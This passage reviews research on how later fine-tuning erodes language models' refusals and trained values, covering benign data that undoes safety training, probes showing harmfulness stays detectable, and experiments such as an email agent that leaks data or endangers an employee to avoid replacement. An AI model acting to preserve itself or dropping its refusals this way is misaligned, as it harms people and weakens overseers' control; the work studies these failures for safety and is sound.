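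The two arguments are compatible because the curvature in the formula is an average. A direction can be flat on average but steep for one fact, so drift along it could erase that fact while barely changing the average loss. Whether rare facts or general skills degrade more would depend on how far training moves the weights in each direction. Researchers could test this by applying Merullo and colleagues' method to a model and then tracking its weights, facts and reasoning during ordinary fine-tuning.

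### A skill can be fragile without looking weak

Sheikh taught a model to reason, then trained it further, and found that versions that perform equally well at first can differ greatly in how well they keep their accuracy. Only the version that had seen each solution about eight times lost accuracy after twenty fast training steps on everyday instructions.

That test was deliberately harsh, so Sheikh also tried a more realistic next stage of one pass through 8,544 of these instructions at the original learning rate. Another harsh test used twenty training steps on puzzles whose example answers contained no reasoning. A third version of the model trained on the same 579 problems as the fragile version, equally often, but with a new solution each time. In every test, Sheikh opened the reasoning block for the model.

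| Training solutions | Before | After everyday instructions | After puzzles with bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 94.7% | 94.5% | 91.7% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 22.5% |
| 579 problems, new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.2% |

The last two versions had practiced the same problems, so the damage came from repeating the same texts. The effect went in the same direction in repeated runs, but its size varied widely. After the harsh test on everyday instructions, the extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points.

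The fragile version retained its mathematical ability. After either harsh test, five steps of practice on new worked solutions closed nearly all of the gap with the version that had seen each solution once. Training on the reasoning format alone worked about as well, even after the puzzles. Adding the word "Wait" when the model stopped too soon recovered 41% of the extra loss after the everyday instructions and 6.5% after the puzzles.

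Part of the fragility came from the training method. Sheikh trained only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model, and kept training the same adapter in the next stage. Repetition had enlarged one of the adapter's two factors, so later updates moved the weights about 1.6 times as far. When Sheikh merged the adapter into the model and started a new one, the fragile version lost nothing during the pass through everyday instructions. The size of the updates doesn't explain all of the fragility, though, because in the harsh test on the same instructions this version still lost 9.4 points more than the one that had seen each solution once.

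These results concern a skill the model had already acquired in pretraining. Sheikh also taught it a new skill, multiplying two five-digit numbers in base 7 within a fixed length. The original model solved 0.2% of these problems. After training once on each of 4,480 worked solutions, it solved 66.3%, while the version trained on repeated solutions solved 37.9%. Twenty fast training steps on everyday instructions then erased the new skill in every version, including the two without repeated texts.

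A new skill can disappear at least as abruptly as a new fact. Those twenty steps had a summed learning rate of only 0.006, while the web-page pairs lasted until the sum reached about 0.29. The sums aren't directly comparable, because Sheikh trained an adapter and Xu and colleagues trained all the weights. But in the versions without repeated texts, the same twenty steps barely affected the model's older mathematical ability, so whether a skill was old or new mattered much more here than any general advantage of skills over facts.

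## Why can a few examples undo refusals while knowledge remains?

Refusals are easy to undo because whether a model refuses is largely determined at the very start of its answer, in much the same way for many different requests. A little further training can therefore change the outcome for a large share of these requests at once. The knowledge needed to answer them remains because safety training only kept it out of the replies. Experiments with benign training support this account fairly well, but they also show that knowledge declines if the training continues long enough.

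### From ten examples to ordinary data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on about ten chosen examples could compromise the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat. Ordinary instruction data also weakened refusals, but less. Qi and colleagues suggested that models trained on ordinary data might have forgotten their safety training, or that learning to be helpful might conflict with being harmless, but they didn't test which explanation was right.

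Benign training still weakens refusals in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights on ordinary datasets. In 84 of the 138 resulting models, compliance with harmful test requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7% of them. Training only a LoRA adapter on general instructions raised this to 34–59%, and training all the weights raised it to 54–84%. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to at most 22%. These changes are far larger than the fall of a few percent that CapTrack measured after DPO on professional data.

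The newest models in this experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, date from 2025, and the results may not carry over to the much larger commercial assistants of 2026. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model released after GPT-3.5, complied with fewer unsafe requests after Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained it on ordinary instructions through OpenAI's own interface in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They suspect that OpenAI had built safeguards into the interface, in which case the result doesn't show how the model itself responds to such training. They also cite earlier work in which adversarial training removed GPT-4's safeguards.

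Fraser and colleagues mainly studied how stable safety scores are. They trained two small open models on ordinary instructions, five times each with different random seeds. After four passes through one dataset, Llama 3.2 1B fulfilled 73% of 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. The same trained model could also refuse a request once and fulfill it the next time. Cao and colleagues found that results typically differed by 5 points between seeds, and by 26 in one case. A gap of a few points between two runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but most of the increases in Llama 3.1 8B are too large for chance to explain.

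### Refusals fall first and knowledge later

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured refusals and knowledge in the same models after training on 100 and on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply, and the models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Model and training | Unsafe replies: before | After 100 | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
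|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, most of the refusals disappeared within the first 100 examples. Further training changed refusals little, but MMLU scores kept falling. After 100 examples, Llama had lost 13.6 of the 43.6 points it originally scored above chance, nearly a third, and Qwen had lost about a tenth. Llama's final score was 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it kept little usable knowledge.

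LoRA slowed the loss of both refusals and knowledge. Llama's refusals survived the first 100 examples and then weakened, while its MMLU score fell by only 3 points in total. This run fits the usual description, in which refusals are lost and knowledge remains, better than the runs that changed all the weights.

Refusals can be lost quickly whether they were taught through SFT or DPO. Guo and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama model until it gave no unsafe replies to the test requests. After further training on 100 ordinary examples, it gave unsafe replies to 67.0% of the requests, and after 5,000 examples, to 67.9%.

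### Models still distinguish harmful requests

A model could refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still does but responds differently. Cao and colleagues tested for this difference with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal states as input. They fitted the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to the versions with further training.

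They read the states at two points. One was the last token of the request. The other was the last token of the chat template, the fixed text around a request, where the model computes the first token of its answer. At each point they measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two kinds of request were:

d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless ones) / standard deviation within the two groups

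The ratio of d′ after training to d′ before it measures how much of the separation between harmful and harmless requests remained. At the end of the request, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, it was typically 0.38 in the models with weakened refusals and 0.87 in the others. Harmful requests had moved toward the harmless ones, which had stayed where they were. The more a model's compliance with harmful requests had risen, the less separation remained (rank correlation −0.87).

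Any training on answers changes the states just before an answer, so Cao and colleagues also tracked a property unrelated to harm, the length of the request. The separation between long and short requests fell to 0.58 in the models with weakened refusals and 0.72 in the others. This difference is much smaller than the one for harmfulness, so the general effect of training on answers explains only part of the drift.

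The distinction at the end of the request was less well preserved when the test requests came from sources that were not in the probes' training data. On those requests, the models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation. A probe also shows only that information is available in the model's states, not that the model uses it.

Guo and colleagues similarly argue that benign training disrupts the last steps between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. They took the final layer's state just before the answer from a model that still refused and copied it into one that had stopped refusing. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. The result supports their account less than it seems to, because a model computes its next token directly from that state. Copying it would restore most of the preference even if the damage had occurred much earlier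 in the network.

The speed of recovery also suggests that further training suppresses refusals rather than erasing them. Ten safety examples brought unsafe replies back to 0% after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. But Guo and colleagues don't report how many examples a model with no safety training would need, so the fast recovery could also mean that refusing is quick to learn.

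If refusals work this way, we would expect the knowledge to remain. A model learns about poisons and burglary from its pretraining text, before anyone teaches it to refuse. Safety training makes it start its answer with a refusal, which doesn't require changing that knowledge. Once later training weakens the refusal, the model can answer with what it already knew, without learning anything about poisons from the new examples.

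A high compliance rate doesn't prove that the knowledge is undamaged, because the evaluators check whether a reply helps with the request, not whether it is correct. Fraser and colleagues found replies that counted as fulfilling a request but were essentially harmless.

### One decision applied to many requests

A simple model shows how a small change can affect so many refusals. Suppose that for each harmful request, refusing starts with a lead of m over complying, and later training moves every request toward compliance by the same amount s. The model then complies whenever:

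s > m

If the leads are spread evenly between 1 and 3, a shift of 0.9 changes no replies, a shift of 2 changes half of them, and a shift just above 3 changes them all. Recalling different facts usually doesn't depend on a shared decision like this.

Guo and colleagues looked for this difference in the weights by measuring how strongly small changes in each direction affect the probability of the right answer, for both refusals and answers to science questions. Among the 64 strongest directions in each part of the network, the strongest accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers. This fits the idea that refusals share a common decision, but refusals are also worded much more alike than science answers, which would by itself concentrate the sensitivity in fewer directions.

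But training doesn't weaken refusal equally for every request. Cao and colleagues scored requests on a scale where the original model's average harmless request is at 0 and its average harmful request is at 1. Just before the answer, requests the trained models complied with typically scored 0.39, while those they still refused scored 0.62. The original model's scores were a poor guide to which requests the trained models would refuse. Training therefore shifts some requests further along the scale than others, and the ones the models comply with are not mainly those that were borderline from the start.

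*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) similarly finds that models consistently forget certain safety examples, regardless of how much harmful data the later training contains. The simple model could reproduce this only if the shift were different for each request.

New training data can also push many facts in the same direction, as it did when OLMo's recall of real facts collapsed within 80 steps of training on facts about invented people. Facts and refusals therefore differ in degree, and the difference depends on whether the new data causes such a shared shift.

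### More safety data helps only a little

Guo and colleagues tested whether refusals are fragile because models see so few of them. They gave models extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. Both amounts reduced unsafe replies to 0%, but training on 100 ordinary examples then brought them back.

| Ordinary data | Model | After 256 safety examples | After 10,000 safety examples |
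|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama 3.1 8B | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Alpaca | Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Dolly | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Dolly | Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.6% | 67.8% |

Using about forty times as much safety data reduced the damage in every case, but the models still gave unsafe replies to most of the harmful requests. The amount of data therefore explains some of the fragility, though probably not most of it. But even 10,000 examples are few compared with the pretraining data, so the experiment can't show what happens when safety data is a substantial share of everything a model learns.

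Ung, Sun and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on one safety task and one ability task, in both orders (*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, 2024). Most of the tasks had the same amount of data, about 2,240 examples. Accuracy on the safety task fell by an average of 17.9 points when the ability task came second, while accuracy on the ability task fell by only 3.8 points when the order was reversed. The table shows the points lost on each safety task.

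| Ability task trained second | Recognizing toxic statements | Avoiding stereotypes | Safe dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, four options | 6.9 | 43.5 | 3.2 |
| Commonsense questions, five options | 4.0 | 46.9 | 0.8 |
| Commonsense questions, yes or no | 38.1 | 13.5 | 4.4 |

None of these tasks tests refusals. Ung and colleagues used a model without chat training so that refusals wouldn't interfere with the results. The safety tasks also differ greatly, so averaging their results hides a more specific pattern. Performance on the toxicity task, which has two possible answers, declined most after training on yes-or-no questions, while performance on the stereotype task, which has lettered options, declined most after training on questions with lettered options. Similarly, facts were most vulnerable to new facts that resembled them.

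The stereotype task also resembles refusing in that the correct answer to many of its questions is "can't answer", because the text gives no basis for choosing between two people. The science and commonsense questions always have a definite answer, so training on them may teach the model to stop choosing "can't answer". Ung and colleagues report that the model did much worse on the stereotype questions that lacked the necessary information, which fits this explanation.

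### When new data always complies

Instruction datasets could weaken refusals in the same way. Nearly all of their thousands of examples pair a request with a helpful reply, which trains the model to comply. The content is benign, but this training conflicts with the model's tendency to open an answer with a refusal.

Cao and colleagues' results show that training on examples that always comply isn't enough on its own to weaken refusals. In the seven main models, 54 of 63 LoRA runs on general or coding instructions weakened refusals, compared with 3 of 42 runs on mathematics problems or medical exam questions, even though the mathematics and medical datasets also answer every question. Their questions look less like an ordinary user's request, which may be why the habit of always answering didn't spread to harmful requests.

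However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same collection of school mathematics problems, GSM8K, substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. In Cao and colleagues' runs, the same model's refusals survived this training. Both experiments used LoRA, so the difference probably comes from other training settings.

Fraser and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B answer the training instructions itself, then trained it on its own answers. This raised its score for harmful replies much less than training on the original answers did, and the score fell after one pass through one of the datasets. The damage therefore comes largely from how the original answers differ from the model's own. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them changes its weights less.

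Fraser and colleagues call both of their open models instruction-tuned, but they link to versions without instruction training. If they used those versions, the models in that experiment had few refusals to lose.

Another explanation is that a few unusual examples happen to push the weights toward harmful compliance. Guo and colleagues used two measures to select examples that pushed least in that direction. After training on examples selected by the first measure, 53–55% of replies were unsafe, compared with 63–83% after training on random examples. With the second measure, 62–71% were unsafe, and in one model the selected examples did more damage than random ones. Unusual examples can make the loss of refusals worse, but it happens without them. All the selected examples still showed a request receiving an ordinary answer, so this experiment isn't evidence against a general push toward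 compliance.

The best evidence that opposition matters comes from *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, in which Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) gave safety training to models that had learned unsafe content along with ordinary tasks. LLaMA 7B forgot biased, toxic and harmful content much faster than the ordinary tasks, but only when the safety training dealt with the same kind of unsafe content. When it dealt with another kind, the model forgot both at a similar pace.

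Models therefore tend to first forget content that the new data contradicts, whether that content is safe or unsafe. The difference was larger in larger models and absent in GPT-2 Medium, which has 334 million weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small models don't distinguish texts with different meanings well enough to forget them selectively.

The forgotten unsafe behavior was also only suppressed. It returned as soon as the model was exposed to the same unsafe content again, and over several rounds of alternating training the model became more biased than it had been at first.

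### Are refusals stored in a more sensitive place?

Some researchers attribute the fragility to high curvature, because the same change to the weights does more damage where curvature is high. Ung and colleagues found the highest curvature after training on the toxicity and stereotype tasks, which were also the safety tasks that models forgot most. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting across tasks, but the study covered only six tasks, and the table above shows that forgetting also depends heavily on the choice of later task.

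Guo and colleagues found that safety training made refusals about 100 times less sensitive to weight changes in most layers, which seems to contradict this. But after further training on 100 ordinary examples, the sensitivity in one component of the final layer rose to 11.2 times its previous value, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. They conclude that refusals depend on a narrow pathway near the output, which benign training makes fragile again.

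The measure's rise in the final layer may be a result of weaker refusals rather than their cause. The measure averages the squared gradients for refusal answers, which are small when a model is confident in refusing and grow as it becomes less confident.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) predicts that benign training may at first avoid the directions that matter for safety, but that the curvature of the new task then bends its path toward them. The predicted loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so a model an eighth of the way through training would have lost only 1/4,096 of the alignment it would lose by the end.

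Cao and colleagues, however, found no sign of a long safe period before the damage began. In a typical run that weakened refusals, harmful compliance rose by 22 points over 200 steps, with 9 of those points in the first 25 steps. These results don't necessarily contradict the theory, which describes loss rather than compliance rates and may apply only to the very beginning of training.

### What protects refusals

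The most direct way to keep a model refusing harmful requests is to mix refusals into the new data. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained Llama 2 7B on the mixture. They either drew the safety examples at random or chose clear refusals spread evenly across kinds of harm. The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and the last two columns show unsafe replies to a separate, harder set of requests.

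| Safety examples added | Harm score: random | Harm score: chosen | Unsafe replies: random | Unsafe replies: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Without safety examples, the harm score was 2.37. The first 250 or so safety examples brought most of the benefit, and choosing them carefully mattered most when there were few. Too many made the model refuse harmless requests as well. "Llama 2 7B" usually means the version without chat training, so the added examples may have taught the model to refuse instead of preserving refusals it already had.

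Safety examples can also repair a model afterward. In Ung and colleagues' experiment, a third round of training on 5% of the original safety data restored nearly all the lost safety performance but slightly reduced performance on the ability task.

Using different prompt templates for training and testing can help preserve refusals without any safety examples. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama 2 Chat on GSM8K and tested it on 400 harmful requests. With a safety prompt, an opening instruction to be helpful but safe, the original model gave harmful replies to none of them. The trained model gave harmful replies to 18.1% when the researchers used this prompt in both training and testing, and to 1.1% when they used it only in testing.

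Leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it only at use preserves more of its original effect, because the model ties what it learns partly to the prompt it sees during training. If the safety prompt precedes thousands of ordinary answers, the model learns to give ordinary answers after it. With the mismatched prompts, the model solved 30.0% of mathematics problems instead of 33.5%, which was still much better than before training.

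Adding safety examples to the training data almost eliminated harmful replies to requests in a similar style, but harmful replies remained common on 100 requests in a style the examples didn't cover. Using the safety prompt during testing but not training considerably reduced harmful replies to these requests.

LoRA protected refusals well in Guo and colleagues' short runs but much less in the longer Llama run. Most of the models with weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiment had also been trained with LoRA, so LoRA alone isn't a dependable safeguard.

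Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive limits on what such protections cost. For training that combines task data with safety data, the limit is:

loss of task performance ≤ λ × Σ (share of the safety data × difference between the safe answer and the task answer)

Here λ is the weight given to the safety data, and the sum covers only inputs that occur in both datasets. Preserving refusals should therefore reduce task performance only slightly when the task is something like mathematics, whose problems hardly overlap with harmful requests. The reduction should be larger when the task data contains similar requests with different answers.

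Chen and colleagues also analyze training that keeps the weights close to their original values. This limits the loss of safety without requiring any safety data, but in their experiments it also limited how much of the new task the model learned. Those experiments used general instruction data in place of refusals, so they test the theory but do not measure refusals directly.

If the new data contains unsafe examples, it is best to filter them out. Zhao and colleagues found that adding an equal amount of safe data barely reduced toxicity, from 0.45 to 0.43, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Safety training afterward lowered it to 0.05 but cut the score on a reading task from 76.6 to 68.1. They then filtered the data by how fast a trial model forgot each example under safety training, removing those it forgot fastest and training a fresh copy on the rest. This gave a toxicity score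 of 0.11 and a reading score of 77.8.

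## Do values survive later training?

Values can but don't always survive a large amount of later training when the new data doesn't contradict them. Fewer than two hundred contrary examples can change how a model acts. The model may still describe and endorse the old value afterward, so the answer depends on whether researchers test its statements or its behavior.

A model's stated values show in how it answers questions about its priorities or picks between two described courses of action, while the values it acts on show when it has a job to do and following them means giving something up. A model might state that the suffering of hens matters, then recommend the most crowded housing to a farmer who asks for the cheapest. Tests that score written advice fall in between, because giving advice is part of an assistant's real work, but the model gives up nothing by mentioning the hens.

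In most of the experiments below, researchers first teach a model a value and then train it on something else. They can compare this model with one that never learned the value.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Pretraining text includes many stories about machines that turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects a model's choices and whether the effect lasts. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on ordinary web text plus invented documents in which an AI faces a tempting choice and behaves as its developers would want. The invented documents made up about 1% of the total. Researchers call such behavior aligned. Misaligned behavior includes deceiving people, seeking power and resisting shutdown.

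The test used short scenarios with two options. In one, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or its own. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. Both then went through the same post-training: SFT on about two million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. Afterward, with a prompt asking them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the other model still chose it 9% of the time.

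The gap narrowed from 36 points to 25, but only because the ordinary model improved. The comparison isn't exact, since the prompts before and after post-training differed. In some settings, the model with the extra documents got slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in the post-training data, which dealt mostly with misuse and toxic content rather than deception or power-seeking.

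Another model was trained on documents about AI that misbehaves. Before post-training, it chose misaligned options 51% of the time, more often than the ordinary model. After post-training, it chose them less often than the ordinary model, so the effect of the documents reversed rather than just fading. One explanation in the paper is that post-training can more easily correct a behavior when the model has already seen many examples of it.

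These models are small, the questions offer only two options, and the later training included no RL. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model from 2025. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

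On the two-option questions, the version with aligned documents still did best after RL and the version with misaligned documents did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on questions that had no matching documents. In chat tests, which covered behaviors such as deception, blackmail and harmful advice, these two versions scored similarly. They differed clearly on only two tests, and each did better on one. Both scored at least as well as the version without extra documents on every chat test. In tests of agents, which carry out longer tasks using tools, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

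The paper that introduced the original documents gives more weight to what persisted. The differences on the two-option questions lasted through heavy RL, the documents helped in chat without reducing the model's abilities, and the model also improved on some agent tests that resembled the documents. But the paper also reports that documents about misbehaving AI usually helped as much as those about well-behaved AI. What lasted in chat was probably greater familiarity with the subject rather than the particular value the documents described.

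Training on text about well-behaved AI may never have changed how the model acts as an agent, in which case the weak results in the agent tests don't show forgetting. Korbak and colleagues also suggest that 340 million tokens of such text may have been too little, or that the text may need to come earlier in training.

### Compassion for animals

Compassion for animals is a convenient value to track because post-training data, including ordinary safety training, seldom supports or opposes it directly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B assistant on about 2,500 invented documents that associate concern for animals with good outcomes, and a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on general instructions unrelated to animals.

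The scores come from ANIMA, a test that asks for advice on subjects such as farming and wildlife. A second language model checks each answer for specific features, such as consideration of the animals' interests or a less harmful alternative.

| General examples afterward | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

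The first copy's lead of 36 points fell to 6 and then vanished. Its score dropped sharply at first and then recovered a little. The second copy's score rose by 10 points between the last two tests, although the new examples taught it nothing about animals. Training on general instructions also raised the score of a base model without any compassion training, from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. ANIMA therefore measures some general skill at answering questions as well as compassion, so a model's score can change without a change in its values.

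This value may have faded while the one in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted because, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out, their model was already an assistant when it was trained on the documents, whereas Tice and colleagues started from models without instruction training. The amount of text could also matter, since the compassion documents came to about 5 million tokens and the documents about aligned AI to more than 5 billion. The amount of later training can't explain the result, because the value that lasted went through far more of it.

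### Helpfulness data lowered the score and coding data did not

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested whether the subject of the later training matters. They took a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 3,000 compassion documents and, using the same settings, trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 programming examples. On the 30 English questions in a newer version of ANIMA, the starting model scored 60.2%. The helpfulness copy fell to 35.7%, while the programming copy rose to 65.2%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

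After helpfulness training, the model did worse than the starting model on 24 of the 30 questions and better on one, so a few questions don't explain the fall. Its score on questions in other languages also fell, from 38.6% to 22.9%, although all the new examples were in English. But the comparison used only one 8-billion-weight model, one set of compassion documents and one language model as judge.

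Shorter answers could explain part of it, because ANIMA gives credit for considerations that an answer mentions, and a brief answer has less room for them. In one question, a rancher asks about culling wild horses. The model trained on helpfulness data replied with four sentences about methods, permits and costs, and scored 0%. The model trained on code described several options with their drawbacks, including the ethical ones, and scored 100%. The scores are not adjusted for length. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, training on short answers damaged several other abilities.

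Length probably isn't the whole explanation. On a separate test of moral reasoning, the model trained on helpfulness data gave a long answer about caring for a grandmother with dementia, which included an apparently invented citation, and still scored 0%. Two of 20 sampled answers from this model were partly garbled.

The control questions in ANIMA suggest that helpfulness training damaged more than the model's concern for animals. These questions test whether a model avoids extending moral concern to things that plainly can't feel anything. A model that had only stopped caring about animals should do no worse on them, but the score fell from 56% to 22% in the model trained on helpfulness and rose to 78% in the one trained on coding. The helpfulness examples came from Dolly, a dataset with known errors and uneven writing, and may have made the model worse at answering difficult questions.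 Asking both models for answers of the same length, and asking them directly how much animals matter, would help distinguish this from a loss of concern for animals.

The separate test also shows that such scores can be unstable. On 67 English questions, the model trained on code scored 25.5 points higher than the other in one evaluation and only 2.8 points higher in another. The difference on ANIMA is more reliable, since a second evaluation on the English questions gave a similar gap of 32 points.

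RL on only 1,500 examples per version produced even lower scores, 15.4% for the helpfulness version and 30.3% for the coding version. The two runs used different reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during RL, so the difference between them may not be due to the subject of the data. The result conflicts with an earlier experiment in which Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that SFT greatly reduced compassion scores and RL did not.

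Coding data is therefore not always safe for this value, and "helpfulness" may not be what harms it. Seawell and colleagues note that researchers would need to test a third subject, such as mathematics, to tell whether helpfulness data is unusually damaging or coding data is unusually harmless.

### Skills came back while the trained behavior faded

A separate experiment tested a value with a measure closer to action. It used models from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model on documents about its intended values and the reasons for them before showing it examples of the right behavior.

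The documents influence which value the model learns from the examples. In one demonstration, two Llama models were trained on different documents and then on identical examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model's documents explained these preferences by affordability, and the other's explained them by a liking for American things. After training on the examples, the first model preferred cheaper items in art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

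Li and colleagues then tested the method on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent learns that the company may replace it, and it can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The documents and examples taught Qwen3-32B not to cling to its continued existence, partly through Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Harmful actions fell from 54% to 7%.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether this improvement would wash out. They took two released versions of the model, one trained on the documents and then the examples, the other on the examples alone. Both then trained further on ordinary instructions with answers that Qwen had written. At several points, the researchers measured the rate of harmful actions and calculated how much of the improvement was gone:

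share lost = (rate now − rate after value training) / (original rate − rate after value training)

At its worst point, the version trained on examples alone had lost 88% of its improvement, and the version that had also read the documents had lost 39%. If value training had cut the rate of harmful actions from 50% to 10%, these losses would raise it to about 45% and 26%, respectively. Each version went through this further training only once, so a repeat could easily give different percentages.

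Over the same period, both versions improved on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the value training had lowered their scores. An evaluator who checked only GPQA would have concluded that the further training was purely beneficial.

One possible reason for the combination is who wrote the answers. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the examples of good behavior, and learning to write like Claude may have moved Qwen away from habits that its scientific reasoning depended on. Training on answers in Qwen's own style would then bring back both the old reasoning and some of the old behavior. If so, this data was more likely to undo the trained behavior than its subjects suggest.

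The order of training also mattered. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed Qwen's own answers into the value training from the start, the model kept both its science scores and the trained behavior. When they added such answers only at the end, the science scores recovered but the behavior eroded.

### A few contrary examples changed the choice but not the statements

In all these cases, the later data did not show the model acting against the value. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a little of the later data does. In its invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages under rules called the Charter. The Charter gives each voyage to a qualified crew that has had few voyages that year, and it never mentions price. The rival motive is to choose the cheapest crew.

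GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter. After general instruction training, it trained on 8,192 examples of choosing a crew, in which the Charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In test cases where they led to different choices, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time.

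In a second run, they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones in which the dispatcher broke the Charter by choosing the cheapest crew. This model followed the Charter only 13% of the time. The effect was weaker in the reverse experiment, where a model first trained on documents about profit and 164 examples that favored the Charter then cut its profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. A preference for low prices may have been easier to keep because ordinary pretraining text already contains so much about saving money.

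The result is less surprising than it looks, because the 164 examples, though only 2% of the set, were the only ones that distinguished the two motives. They fit choosing the cheapest crew but not following the Charter, while the other 8,028 fit both equally well. Learning from errors would therefore only push the model away from the Charter. When Baines and colleagues used a mixture with 10% of examples favoring each motive, both motives weakened.

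The figures of 90% and 13% show that the documents determined the choice only when the examples didn't determine it. They also come from two separate runs, so they don't show a model that followed the Charter and then stopped. Changing the mix of examples affected behavior more than even large changes in the amount of earlier text, in two smaller models as well.

The model's answers about the Charter hardly changed. The versions with and without the contrary examples recalled its clauses about equally well and were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. An evaluator who only talked to them would probably have missed the difference.

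As the crew favored by the Charter became more expensive, the version without contrary examples kept choosing it at the same rate, while the version with contrary examples chose it much less often. A test in which the right choice costs almost nothing could therefore make a value appear to have survived when the model would abandon it at a higher price.

Changing the training method can have a similar effect, even without contrary examples. Baines and colleagues taught the task to a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, again using only cases in which both motives led to the same crew. After SFT, the Charter documents raised rule-following by 34 points compared with a model that had not read them. After RL without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points, and the models mostly chose the cheapest crew whether or not they had read the documents.

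When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often cited the Charter, sometimes word for word, to narrow down the options, but then picked the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them, but it could still recall parts of the Charter that it did not act on.

These experiments used an invented world and mostly one run per setting. A company's real values also appear in far more of its training data than the Charter did here. Still, the result suggests a danger when most of a dataset is compatible with a value but the few examples that bear on it contradict it.

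### Rewarded rule-breaking

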